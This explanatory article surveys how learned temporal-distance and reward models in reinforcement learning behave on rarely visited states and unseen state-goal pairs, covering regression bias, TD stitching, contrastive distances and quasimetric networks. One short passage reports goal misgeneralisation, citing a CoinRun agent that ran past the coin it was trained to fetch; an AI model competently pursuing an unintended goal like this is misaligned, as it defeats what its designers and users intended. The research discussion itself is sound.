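# How learned distance and reward functions generalise to states an agent rarely visits in training

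## What are learned distance and reward functions, and which states do they learn from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and feedback. Many such agents choose actions using a learned estimate of how well they are doing. A learned distance function estimates how many steps separate the agent from a goal. A learned reward function estimates how good a situation, an action or a written answer is. Both are usually neural networks that engineers fit to recorded experience, in which an agent passes through some situations thousands of times and others once or never. The network returns a number for every situation, and the agent acts on that number even when the training data included nothing similar.

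### The basic terms, in a world of two rooms

A gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent moves one square at a time, can illustrate the basic terms. This one has two rooms, west and east, each five squares by five. A wall one square thick separates them, and its only doorway is at the southern end. The agent's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are moves north, south, east or west. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

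Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 trajectories of at most 30 steps. In 970 of them it starts in the west room and never leaves. In 20 it starts in the east room and stays there, and it goes through the doorway in only 10. The training distribution of any estimate fitted to these trajectories is how often each state, or each pair of state and goal, appears in them. An input is out of distribution if it is absent from the data, or so rare that the data barely constrain the estimate there. Coverage is how well the data represent the states that a particular policy would visit. These trajectories give excellent coverage for a policy that patrols the west room and very poor coverage for one that goes back and forth between the rooms.

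At each step the agent receives a reward, a number that designers use to mark good and bad outcomes. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward under a given policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, rewards and a discount factor. If one agent must reach many different goals, its policy and value function also take the goal as an input. V(s, g) is then the value of state s when the goal is g, and Q(s, a, g) is the value if the agent first takes action a.

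### Temporal distance and its link to value

The temporal distance from one state to another is the number of steps an agent needs to get there, under a stated policy or under the best one. The two squares that face each other across the northern end of the wall are two squares apart on the map, but the best policy needs ten steps to get from one to the other: four south, two east through the doorway and four north. An agent that wanders may need sixty. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, therefore treat whose policy a distance reflects as a key question, and the training methods below differ in whose policy their distances reflect.

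Distance and value are the same thing under a suitable reward. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, give the agent −1 at every step and end the episode when it reaches the goal. From ten steps away the best possible total is −10, and any detour makes it worse. In symbols, the optimal value is 0 at the goal and elsewhere satisfies

$$V(s,g) = -1 + \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[V(s',g)],$$

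where s′ is the next state. Writing V = −d turns this into d(s, g) = 1 + min E[d(s′, g)], which is one step plus the distance that remains after the best move. Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same recursion for a fixed policy, with an average over next states and no minimum.

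Discounting bends the relation without breaking it. For an environment without chance, Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, use the exact form

$$V^*(s,g) = -\frac{1-\gamma^{d^*(s,g)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, ten steps correspond to a value of −9.56, two hundred steps to −86.6 and four hundred to −98.2. The value never falls below −100, so long distances all have similar values. Near the goal, an error of one unit in the value changes the implied distance by about one step, but at four hundred steps the same error changes it by more than forty. A critic can therefore have a low average error and still rank faraway states poorly.

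### Three ways to train a distance predictor

A distance predictor is a trained network that takes a state and a goal and estimates the temporal distance between them. The most direct way to train one is regression on step counts. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) draw two states from one trajectory, at steps *i* and *j*, and train the network by least squares to output *j* − *i*. The method works well with camera images, and a real robotic hand used it to learn to turn a valve in eight hours, with ten human preference labels to specify the goal.

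The network learns how long the recorded policy took to get from one state to another, including detours. It also never receives a target longer than an episode, which biases its estimates towards zero, although Hartikainen and colleagues did not find this a major limitation in practice. Drawing both states from the same trajectory adds a subtler bias, because every training example is then a trip that succeeded. Hartikainen and colleagues give an example with two routes to a goal. The short route takes two steps but often ends in a trap, and the longer one always arrives. Failed attempts never produce a pair that ends at the goal, so the learned distance is two steps however unlikely success is. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues point out that the distances also change during training because the policy does, and they offer data from a fixed random policy as an alternative.

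Temporal-difference (TD) learning needs only a single transition and a goal. The target distance for a state is one step plus the network's current estimate from the next state. In the two-room world, the network first learns that a square next to the goal is one step away, then that the next square out is two steps away, and so on outwards. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *GTRL* that information travels one step per update, so a goal T steps away needs on the order of T updates, and each update inherits the error of the one before.

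TD learning can also combine trajectories. If one trajectory runs from the west room to the doorway and another from the doorway into the east room, TD learning can use both to estimate the distance of the whole trip, even though nobody recorded it. Combining parts of separate trajectories to solve a pair of start and goal never seen together is called stitching. Trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state except in small worlds. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path almost never does. For the fly, stitching depends on generalisation, because it works only if the network gives similar values to similar states.

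Myers and colleagues observe that Q-learning-style TD methods, which assume the agent takes the best action at the next step, typically estimate the distance under the best policy. Monte Carlo methods, which fit the network to complete recorded outcomes, often estimate the distance under the policy that gathered the data. This second distance is less useful for an agent meant to improve on its data, yet Monte Carlo methods often perform better. Myers and colleagues leave open whether learning the wrong policy's distance does more harm than the accumulated errors of TD learning.

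Contrastive learning replaces the number by a classification task. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, show the network a state and action together with a candidate future state. In positive examples the candidate is a later state of the same trajectory, at a random delay that favours the near future. In negative examples it is a state from a random point in the data. The score that best separates the two is

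$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

where p(g | s, a) is the discounted probability of being at g later on and p(g) is how common g is in the data. For a fixed goal the denominator is a constant and does not affect which action scores best. Between goals it does matter, because the same chance of arrival earns a higher score when the goal is rare. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, remove this dependence by subtracting the score from the score of the goal with itself, which gives d(s, g) = log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)]. If the agent can stay at the goal and the trip takes a fixed number of steps, this distance is proportional to that number. It also obeys the triangle inequality, by which a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct distance, a rule that quasimetric networks have built into their structure.

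All three methods can learn from the same trajectories, as *ChronoSRL* (2026) notes for contrastive learning and step counts, but they handle cross-room pairs of states differently. Regression gets a target for such a pair only from the ten trajectories that used the doorway. TD learning can build a target by combining pieces of different trajectories. In contrastive learning, most cross-room pairs appear only as negatives, so training lowers their scores whether the true trip is ten steps or eighteen.

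### Relabelling

Relabelling lets an agent learn from an attempt that missed its goal. Afterwards, the training procedure replaces the original goal with a state the agent did reach and recomputes the rewards. For example, if an agent told to reach the doorway ends up in the north-west corner, its attempt can be used as a successful trip to that corner. This is valid because the goal affects the agent's choices but not how the world responds to them. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist, which can later be treated as a successful walk to the dentist. The usual version, hindsight experience replay, picks a goal that the agent achieved later in the same episode.

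The choice of substitute goals determines which pairs enter the training distribution. In principle, every transition could be relabelled with every goal, but this can be slow. On a benchmark with 512 goals, Matthews and colleagues found that plain relabelling with all of them ran 264 times slower than their network, which outputs the values for all goals at once. Most methods use only one or a few substitutes. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the standard procedure draws from three sources: the current state, a later state of the same trajectory, and a random state from the whole dataset. Only the random draws regularly pair a west-room square with an east-room goal.

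Some methods cannot use those random draws. Transitive RL, a recent method, estimates the length of a long trip by joining two shorter ones at an intermediate state. That state must lie between the start and the goal on a single trajectory. Chowdhury and colleagues, who set out to fix the method, prove that a start and goal that never appear on the same trajectory never receive a training target. In a lookup table, the pair would keep its initial value. In a neural network, updates for other pairs will change that value, but nothing constrains it to match the correct distance.

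### Reward models and comparisons

Many tasks have no goal state that anyone could point to. For these, engineers train a reward model, a network that estimates how much reward a state, action or response deserves, often from human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's own trajectories and asked which they preferred. The model gives each moment of a clip a reward r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the totals into a probability that the person prefers clip 1:

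$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum r(1)}{\exp \sum r(1) + \exp \sum r(2)}.$$

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. As in chess ratings, each probability depends on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, the predicted split is even. A lead of one unit gives a 73% probability that the option with the higher total is preferred, and a lead of three units gives 95%.

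For language models, the prompt serves as the state and the response as the action. Liu and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking who is president of South Africa, for which the rater preferred a response naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. The reward model is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score.

The formula contains only differences, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. In the two-room world, suppose people compare clips within each room but never across rooms, and no clip shows the doorway. Adding any fixed amount to the reward of every east-room square would then fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons can therefore show which squares are better within each room, but which room the network scores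 higher depends on how it generalises.

### Four things that "rarely visited" can mean

The simplest case is a state that rarely appears in training. If the far corner of the east room appears in three trajectories out of 1,000, the network has little training data for that corner, whatever the goal. Hartikainen and colleagues hold that a learned distance is meaningful only on states from its training distribution, so they choose goals from states the agent has already visited.

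A familiar state and a familiar goal can also form an unfamiliar pair. The two-room world has 51 squares, counting the doorway, and so 2,601 ordered pairs of start and goal. Nearly half of these, 1,250, have one end in each room, and only ten trajectories give direct evidence about them. Visiting every square many times would not by itself add more. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested this case with an agent that carries boxes between neighbouring quarters of a board in training. It must then carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter, so the starting and target layouts are each familiar but their combination is new. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) analyses this situation as combinatorial generalisation, assuming that the separate trajectories contain the information for a connecting path. An unfamiliar pair can also lead to unfamiliar states. In the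 box task, an agent may leave some boxes in the middle quarter and drop another early in the final one, an arrangement that never occurred in training.

Some goals cannot be reached from the current state. Suppose the door between the rooms locked behind the agent as it entered the east room. West-room squares would still be real and very common in the data, but their distance from the east room would be infinite. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, study this problem in a gridworld where an agent collects a sword and a shield and can never put them down, so once it has the sword it cannot reach any state without it. Ordinary relabelling supplies no examples of unreachable goals, because it takes each goal from later in a trajectory, where the agent did reach it. A standard network also cannot represent the value of an unreachable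 goal, which is minus infinity. The network used by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine instead predicts a probability for each number of steps, with a last category for everything beyond a limit.

Finally, the input may be an impossible state, such as the agent inside the wall or a picture of the rooms with no agent in it. No trajectory will contain such an input, but a program can generate one when it predicts future situations. Zhao and colleagues give the examples of an agent walled in by lava, which their world never produces, and an observation with no agent. Exploring for longer can add rare states and many missing pairs to the training data. It cannot produce a successful trip to an unreachable goal or a visit to an impossible state, so someone has to construct training examples for those two cases.

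### Three uses of the estimate

How much a bad estimate matters depends on where the agent's software uses it. Some methods use it as a training reward. Hartikainen and colleagues reward the policy with the negative of the learned distance at every state it passes through, and *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes the same reward with a predictor trained on imagined trajectories. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists temporal distance among the kinds of reward model. When used as a reward, the estimate scores the states the policy visits during training, and engineers can keep refitting it to new data from those states. Christiano and colleagues did this by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. After training, the agent no longer needs the estimate, but the policy retains whatever it learned from the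 estimate's errors.

The estimate can instead serve as a critic, which predicts future reward rather than scoring only the present moment, and is used to train the actor, the part of the agent that chooses actions. The contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues trains the actor to pick the action with the highest score, using states and goals drawn at random from past experience. With the two-room data, these draws would often pair a state in one room with a goal in the other, and the critic's training data contain few successful trips between rooms.

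A planner uses the estimate when choosing actions. In *Time-to-Goal* (2026), a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, simulates candidate action sequences in a compressed representation. The planner averages the learned distance to the goal over the last few predicted states of each sequence, executes the start of the sequence with the lowest average, and plans again. Many planners sample sequences and concentrate the search on the better ones. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) notes that such a search ranks candidates only by the objective it minimises. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine instead build a graph whose nodes are stored observations and whose edge lengths are predicted distances, then search for the shortest path.

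*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports one case where a learned distance helped a planner and another where it failed. With the world model's original cost, the planner's success rate fell from 94% on nearer goals to 26% on goals four times as far ahead. With a learned temporal cost, it was 98% on both. On another trained copy of the world model, whose one-step predictions were about three and a half times less accurate, the learned cost succeeded only 34% of the time, while a simple cost based on estimated position succeeded 70% of the time. The paper attributes this failure to predicted states drifting away from the codes of real observations, so that the distance network was extrapolating.

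Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent that performed well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. For example, an agent trained to fetch the coin in the video game CoinRun ran past it to the end of the level. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal.

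## What goes wrong when a state, or a pair of state and goal, is missing from the data?

Step-count regression leaves failed attempts out of its data by design, because it learns only from attempts that reach the goal. Suppose a goal lies across an icy ledge. One attempt in ten gets across in 5 steps. In the other nine, the agent slips and wanders until the episode ends at 50 steps. Every training target for this start and goal is 5, so the network learns a distance of 5. But an agent that can start again after each failure will fail nine times, on average, before it succeeds, so the expected total is 9 × 50 + 5 = 455 steps.

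More generally, if an attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success takes k steps and a failure T steps, the expected cost is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,T + k.$$

The learned distance is k, whatever p is. Suppose a safe path around the ice always takes 20 steps. The predictor rates the ledge as shorter however small the chance of crossing it, although the ledge is quicker on average only when p is above about 0.77. More data would not correct the error, because a million attempts would produce a hundred thousand targets of 5 and none from failures.

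### Why the regression ignores failed trips

Hartikainen and colleagues build the selection into their definition of distance:

$$d^\pi(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,j-i \mid s_i = s,\; s_j = g,\; j \ge i\,].$$

This is the average number of steps from s to g in trajectories that visited s and then g. Limiting the average to these trajectories is a practical choice, because in a large or continuous state space, two states chosen independently would almost never appear in the same trajectory.

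Akella (2023), in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, uses Bayes' rule to show what the condition removes. With enough data, regression gives the same answer as a classifier that predicts how many steps h lie between a state and a goal, followed by an average over its predictions. The ideal classifier outputs

$$P(h \mid s,a,g) = \frac{p(g \text{ after } h \text{ steps} \mid s,a)\,P(h)}{p(g \mid s,a)},$$

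where P(h) is how often training looks h steps ahead and the denominator is the overall chance of finding the agent at the goal. Dividing by that chance makes the probabilities add up to one. It also erases the difference between a goal the agent nearly always reaches and one it hardly ever reaches. Akella compares an action that has a 1% chance of putting the agent at the goal after one step, and no chance later, with an action that puts it there for certain from the first step onwards. The average delay is exactly one step for the unreliable action and more than one for the reliable action, since the agent is still at the goal at later steps. An agent that minimises this distance picks the action that is a hundred times less likely to succeed.

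The error is larger still when a failure is permanent. In another of Akella's examples, a risky action reaches the goal in one step with probability p and otherwise traps the agent permanently, while a safe action always takes two steps. With a reward of −1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and p = 0.1, the true values are −90.1 for the risky action and −1.99 for the safe one. The regression gives them distances of 1 and 2, so it wrongly ranks the risky action higher. As the discount factor approaches 1, the loss from this mistake grows without limit.

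Such distances can also break the triangle inequality. Suppose state A leads half the time to state B and otherwise to a safe route that reaches the goal three steps after leaving A. B leads half the time to the goal and otherwise to a trap. The learned distances from A to B and from B to the goal are both 1, but the learned distance from A to the goal is 2.67, because most of the trips that arrive took the safe route. No network that obeys the triangle inequality can fit all three distances. A planner that adds up short distances would get 2 for the route through B, and this total doesn't account for the half of trips from B that end in the trap.

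### Keeping the chance of failure in the estimate

The expected number of steps is not always a usable replacement. The figure of 455 assumes that the agent can try again after a slip. If one slip ends the task for good, the expected number is infinite for every route with any risk, so it cannot be used to rank those routes. Akella instead trains a network to predict, for each number of steps, the probability that the agent will be at the goal after exactly that many. These probabilities do not have to add up to one, so a goal the agent seldom reaches gets a low probability for every number of steps. This takes only a small change to the code, which replaces a single choice among the numbers of steps with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each. On a set of simulated goal-reaching tasks, such as pushing an object with a robot arm, this method had a good success rate throughout, while distance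 regression failed at almost all of them. However, Akella also found that maximising the chance of arrival gives an agent little incentive to arrive soon.

The contrastive distance of Myers and colleagues, log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)], also reflects the chance of failure, and it obeys the triangle inequality even in worlds that involve chance. If the agent gets only one attempt at the icy ledge and can stay at the goal once it arrives, p(g | s) is 0.1 × γ⁵. Converted into steps at γ = 0.99, the distance is 5 for the walk plus 229 for the risk, compared with 20 for the safe path. At γ = 0.999, the same risk adds about 2,300 steps. The ranking is now right, but the distance is no longer a travel time, and the number of steps added for a given risk depends on the discount factor.

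Hartikainen and colleagues keep the regression but change how the agent uses it. Their policy failed to learn the valve task in simulation when it simply moved to reduce the learned distance. They therefore train it to minimise the sum of the distances at every state along the way, which discourages risky actions that often leave the agent far from the goal. They prove that this produces the right behaviour under certain assumptions. However, the network must still predict a long distance from the trap to the goal, and the regression has no target for that pair because no trajectory runs from one to the other. Selection also doesn't fully explain the improvement. Summing the distances works better even in their simulated tasks, where each action has a fixed result, and Hartikainen and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why.

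Hindsight relabelling introduces a similar bias into TD learning. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates it with a short path along the edge of a cliff and a longer, better one. Relabelling changes the goal of walks that end in a fall, so those falls no longer count as failures to reach the original goal. Successful walks keep that goal, so the agent underestimates the danger and takes the short path. Choosing the goal after seeing the outcome is the same as drawing the next state from p(s′ | s, a, g) rather than p(s′ | s, a), which overstates the probability of reaching the goal.

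If every action has only one possible result, the two distributions are identical. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that hindsight relabelling is unbiased in such deterministic environments, which include many of the usual robotics simulations. This helps explain why relabelling works so well on standard benchmarks, and it means those benchmarks are poor tests for the bias. For environments with random outcomes, *USHER* (2022) reweights the relabelled samples to cancel the bias, which raised success rates in a range of them.

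### Episode length and the behaviour policy

Episode length limits the regression targets, which is another kind of selection because slow trips drop out of the data. Suppose half of all trips between two states take 20 steps and half take 60, and episodes end after 50. The true average is 40 steps, but the network learns 20. A trip that begins late in an episode has even less time to finish.

Long distances also get few examples. A 30-step trajectory contains thirty pairs of states one step apart but only one pair thirty steps apart. With the sampling that Hartikainen and colleagues use, the average target in such a trajectory is 7.5 steps. They note that the bias is smaller for shorter distances, but a planner that has to compare faraway goals relies on the longer ones. In TD learning, the length of a trajectory does not limit the distances that can be learned.

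The learned distances also depend on the behaviour policy, the policy that collected the data. If the agent improves, old trajectories overstate how long it now needs to travel between states. Hartikainen and colleagues therefore fit the predictor only to recent experience. They call this a main limitation of their method and suggest that without it, the predictor could be trained in advance on old data.

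Refitting to new data causes a different problem if the distance is also used to determine when the agent has succeeded. In the method of Venkattaramanujam and colleagues, an episode ends as soon as the predicted distance to the goal falls below a threshold, ε. Suppose ε is 5, and early in training the policy takes 12 steps to get from a certain spot to the goal. Later it takes only 4, so the spot falls within the threshold and the agent gets credit for reaching the goal without getting any closer than before. They call this the expanding ε-sphere, and observed it with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where the predicted distances to a fixed point shrank as training went on.

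A predictor fitted to random actions, which the robot took for a fixed number of steps at the end of each episode, showed much less of this growth. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues recommend random actions for that reason, although the resulting distances reflect random movement rather than the behaviour of the agent that will use them. In their experiments, the two kinds of predictor led to similar success, measured by the robot's true position. The growth also did not appear when a goal specified the robot's whole state instead of only its position.

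### A goal that the training data left out

Episodes commonly end at the goal, which can remove the goal from the training data. For example, in *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 200,000 recorded transitions from a 13-by-13 gridworld with four rooms. Each transition consisted of a state, an action and the next state. Because every episode ended when the agent reached the goal, no transition started from the goal square.

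A separate part of the network, the decoder, reads the agent's position from the world model's compressed representation. When the agent stood on the goal, the decoded position was off by 10.5 squares, most of the width of the world, compared with about 0.005 squares for every other position. The planner used decoded positions to score its candidate plans, so no imagined plan could appear to end at the goal, and the planner's success rate was 0.00.

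Li and colleagues then changed only the data collection, letting the agent walk through the goal and carry on. The success rate rose to 1.00 in every training run of both model versions they tested.

None of the standard accuracy measures had shown the fault. Predictions of the next state, longer simulated sequences and decoded positions all looked perfect before and after the repair, because the measures used states from the same distribution as the training data, which did not contain the goal. Even a test that covered every square equally could easily have missed the fault. If the goal were one square in a hundred, an error of 10.5 squares there would raise the average error to only about 0.11 squares. That error affects planning much more than it affects the average, because the planner compares every plan with the goal.

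Missing data is easy to confuse with inaccurate long-range prediction, because both make plans fail. Li and colleagues saw the second problem in a separate task with a simulated arm, where the data did include the goal. The arm first moved towards the goal and then drifted away. Four times as much training and thirty-two times as much planning did not solve the problem. In the gridworld, by contrast, adding the missing state to the data was enough.

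The evidence is one short appendix about one small world, and it concerns a decoded position, not a learned temporal distance. The same convention can still affect distance predictors. In the method of Venkattaramanujam and colleagues, the episode ends when the agent reaches the edge of the ε-sphere around the goal, so the agent gets no practice at reaching the goal from states inside the sphere.

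Some gaps in the data do less damage. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues also had the four-legged robot learn to reach stable body positions, in a 41-dimensional state space that no agent could cover fully. The robot made progress, which they took as a sign that the predictor generalises to states that were rare or absent in its training data. This evidence is indirect, because the robot could make progress on average even if the predictor had large errors at particular states.

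### Familiar states and goals that never appeared together

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* examines data in which every state is common but some pairs are absent. Its starting point is that datasets often come from several policies, for example several users with different habits. Write β_h for the policy of user h. If a single policy β imitates the pooled data, choosing each action as often as the users together chose it in that state, then β visits every state exactly as often as the users did. One might therefore expect the pairs of state and later state to match as well. The paper proves that they need not:

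$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\,p^{\beta_h}(g \mid s)\,p^{\beta_h}(s)\,\big] \neq p^{\beta}(g \mid s)\,p^{\beta}(s)$$

for some choices of users, s and g. The left side is how often a state and a later goal occur together in the data, and the right side is how often they occur together when the pooled policy acts.

A pair of state and goal can be missing from even an infinite dataset. The proof uses a world with five states, in which one user's route passes from state 2 to state 3 and another's passes from state 3 to state 4, but nobody goes from 2 to 4. Suppose half of the trajectories run 2, 3, 5 and the other half run 1, 3, 4. At state 3 the pooled policy moves to 4 half the time, so an agent that starts at 2 reaches 4 in half of its attempts. That pair never occurs in the data, however many trajectories are collected. *Closing the Gap* defines combinatorial generalisation as the difference between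 a method's performance on the pairs that the pooled policy produces and its performance on the pairs in the data.

Step-count regression has no target for the trip from 2 to 4, whereas TD learning can stitch one together at state 3. *Closing the Gap* tested methods that lack this mechanism and learn by imitation. Given a state and a goal that the trajectory reached later, they copy the recorded action. These methods had done well on a popular set of maze datasets intended to test stitching, but most of the test pairs in those mazes were already in the training data. The paper's experiments therefore used new data from the same mazes, collected with each policy moving only within its own region, and tested the agents on trips between regions.

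Two imitation methods struggled on these trips, one based on a plain network and one on a transformer. Training the transformer on ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers had no effect. Creating the missing pairs did help. The procedure takes a recorded state and goal, finds a state close to that goal in another trajectory, and makes a later state from that trajectory the new goal for the original state. With this addition, both methods improved on five of six maze tasks. But the procedure depends on judging which states are close, and the paper used straight-line distance, which can be badly wrong for two states on opposite sides of a thin wall.

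Bortkiewicz and colleagues asked whether TD learning is necessary for stitching. Their box-carrying task has no walls, and every move can be undone. Because its states are discrete, they could determine exactly which ones had occurred in training. Each agent collected 500 million transitions, and they repeated most of the training runs five times. The actions came directly from the critic, so a separately trained actor could not have caused a failure.

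In the first test, the agent practised moves between neighbouring quarters of a six-by-six board and was then tested on diagonal moves. With a single box, DQN, a TD method, was nearly perfect on both the training task and the diagonal task. Two Monte Carlo methods, including the contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues, did much worse on the diagonal task than in training. The agent meets few unseen arrangements when there is only one box, so the missing pairs probably explain their failure. DQN got steadily worse as Bortkiewicz and colleagues added boxes, and with four boxes it succeeded in 0% of the diagonal tests. When they inspected the runs, they found more and more failures at arrangements absent from training. TD learning had coped with the missing pairs, but the agent reached missing states while trying to solve them.

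A second test removed that complication. During training, some boxes started on their targets. In the test none did, so the agent had to move more boxes than it ever had before. Every arrangement it could meet was familiar, and only the combination of start and goal was new. On a five-by-five board, the contrastive method still performed well when it had to move four boxes after training to move only three. With three boxes, one of them already in place during training, most Monte Carlo and TD methods had small gaps between training and test performance. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues think explored too little. The gaps grew for all methods when training left fewer boxes to move.

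Monte Carlo training has no rule for joining trajectories, so any stitching it achieves must come from how the network generalises. Results from larger networks support this explanation. When Bortkiewicz and colleagues replaced a two-layer critic of 256 units per layer with a much deeper one of 1,024 units per layer, the gap narrowed for both TD and Monte Carlo training. They conclude that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between the two methods.

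The benefit of larger critics for the box-moving agents is hard to reconcile with the result in *Closing the Gap*, where extra layers did not help the transformer, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The transformer imitated actions from a fixed dataset in which each policy stayed in one region. The box-moving agents trained critics on data they kept collecting, and the researchers measured the benefit of size only in the test where every arrangement was familiar. No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so it remains open whether a larger critic would also help with pairs from separate regions of a fixed dataset.

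Building the triangle inequality into the network has had mixed results too. Myers and colleagues report that their distance makes stitching possible in controlled tests. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that a version of that method learned more slowly on the second box task than the plain contrastive method and had a wider gap between training and test performance. They suggest this is because every trip on the board takes as long in one direction as in the other, so a network designed to represent different distances in the two directions gains nothing from the extra structure.

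## What decides how a predictor fills the gaps in its data?

Training constrains a predictor only at the pairs of state and goal in its data, and many functions fit those pairs equally well. Suppose the data from the two-room world cover every trip within one room and every trip to or from the doorway, but no trip between rooms. The correct distances fit these data exactly, and so does the map distance, which adds the squares moved east or west to the squares moved north or south and ignores the wall. But the map distance is wrong for 800 of the 1,250 trips between rooms. For example, the trip between the squares on either side of the wall's northern end takes ten steps, but its map distance is 2.

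More data of the same kind would not distinguish between the two functions. The network's output for the missing pairs depends on its architecture, which makes some functions easier to learn than others, and on the training objective, the quantity that training maximises or minimises. Researchers call the resulting tendency to learn some functions rather than others inductive bias. A plain network that receives map coordinates tends to give similar outputs for similar coordinates, which makes it more likely to learn the map distance.

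### Values that leak through walls

*Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) demonstrated the problem in a flat world with walls, where a network estimated the value of each position from its coordinates. The true value changed abruptly at a wall, but the network smoothed out the change, so values on one side distorted the estimates on the other. With Monte Carlo training, these errors stayed in narrow bands along the walls. They spread much further with TD learning, which trains each estimate partly on other estimates.

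Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this error overgeneralisation: the network gives similar values to states that look close but are many steps apart. They consider it a fundamental bottleneck in offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Their main example is a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze, with data made up of short trajectories. They compared two methods:

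- GCIVL is a TD method that learns state values from recorded transitions. It used a plain network.
- QRL, or quasimetric reinforcement learning, comes from *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023). It used an architecture called IQE, whose outputs always obey the triangle inequality.

GCIVL gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. QRL's values followed the length of the actual path.

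The two methods differ in both architecture and objective, so Kang and colleagues swapped the architectures. GCIVL with IQE leaked much less, while QRL with a plain network was unstable and failed to learn usable values. They conclude that QRL's advantage comes from its architecture, not its objective. That is convincing for the leak, but the objective still affected success. In mazes, GCIVL with IQE did better than GCIVL with a plain network but not as well as QRL with IQE.

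The results were very different for a robot arm. On OGBench, a standard set of offline goal-reaching tasks, QRL moved a single cube to its target in 5% of attempts, compared with 53% for GCIVL with a plain network. In a scene with a drawer, a window and locks, QRL succeeded in 5% of attempts and GCIVL in 42%. QRL failed on these tasks with either architecture, while GCIVL still worked with IQE, although it tended to do worse than with a plain network. The QRL objective therefore caused the near-total failure, and IQE caused a smaller drop in performance.

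### What the triangle inequality can and cannot do

IQE is one of several quasimetric networks. A quasimetric is a distance that is never negative, is zero from a state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality,

$$d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c).$$

Unlike an ordinary distance, it may differ by direction, as when climbing a hill takes longer than coming down.

Let a and c be the squares on the west and east sides of the wall at its northern end, and let b be the doorway. In the data, a to b takes 5 steps and b to c takes 5, but there is no recorded trip from a to c. A quasimetric network that has learned the two shorter distances cannot output more than 10 for the distance from a to c, while a plain network could output 40.

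The triangle inequality gives no useful lower bound here. Rearranged, it becomes d(a, c) ≥ d(a, b) − d(c, b). Both distances on the right are 5, so the bound is 0, and the network may still output 2. The map distance is also a valid quasimetric, so the triangle inequality alone cannot rule out overgeneralisation. The lower bound helps only when the two known distances differ. If a were 20 steps from the doorway and c were 5, a and c would have to be at least 15 steps apart.

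A false short distance also makes the distances between other pairs of squares too short. If the network outputs 2 for the trip from a to c, the triangle inequality limits the distance from the square west of a to the square east of c to at most 4, although that trip really takes 12 steps. Of the 625 trips from west to east, 250 would get distances that are too short. A planner would treat the false shortcut, or wormhole, as a real route. False long distances are less of a problem, because correct distances along another route limit how large they can be.

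Something else must therefore push the estimates up. QRL does this through its objective, which Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, write as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\,[d_\theta(s,g)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_\theta(s,s') \le 1$$

for every recorded transition from s to s′. Each recorded step limits the distance between two neighbouring states, and the triangle inequality extends those limits to longer routes. Raising every distance as far as the limits allow gives the length of the shortest route, so the trip from a to c gets 10 rather than 2. This works in a world without chance if the data cover enough transitions and enough pairs of state and goal. The formula also suggests why QRL fails with a plain network. Without the triangle inequality, nothing limits the distance between states that are not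 neighbours, so training can raise it indefinitely.

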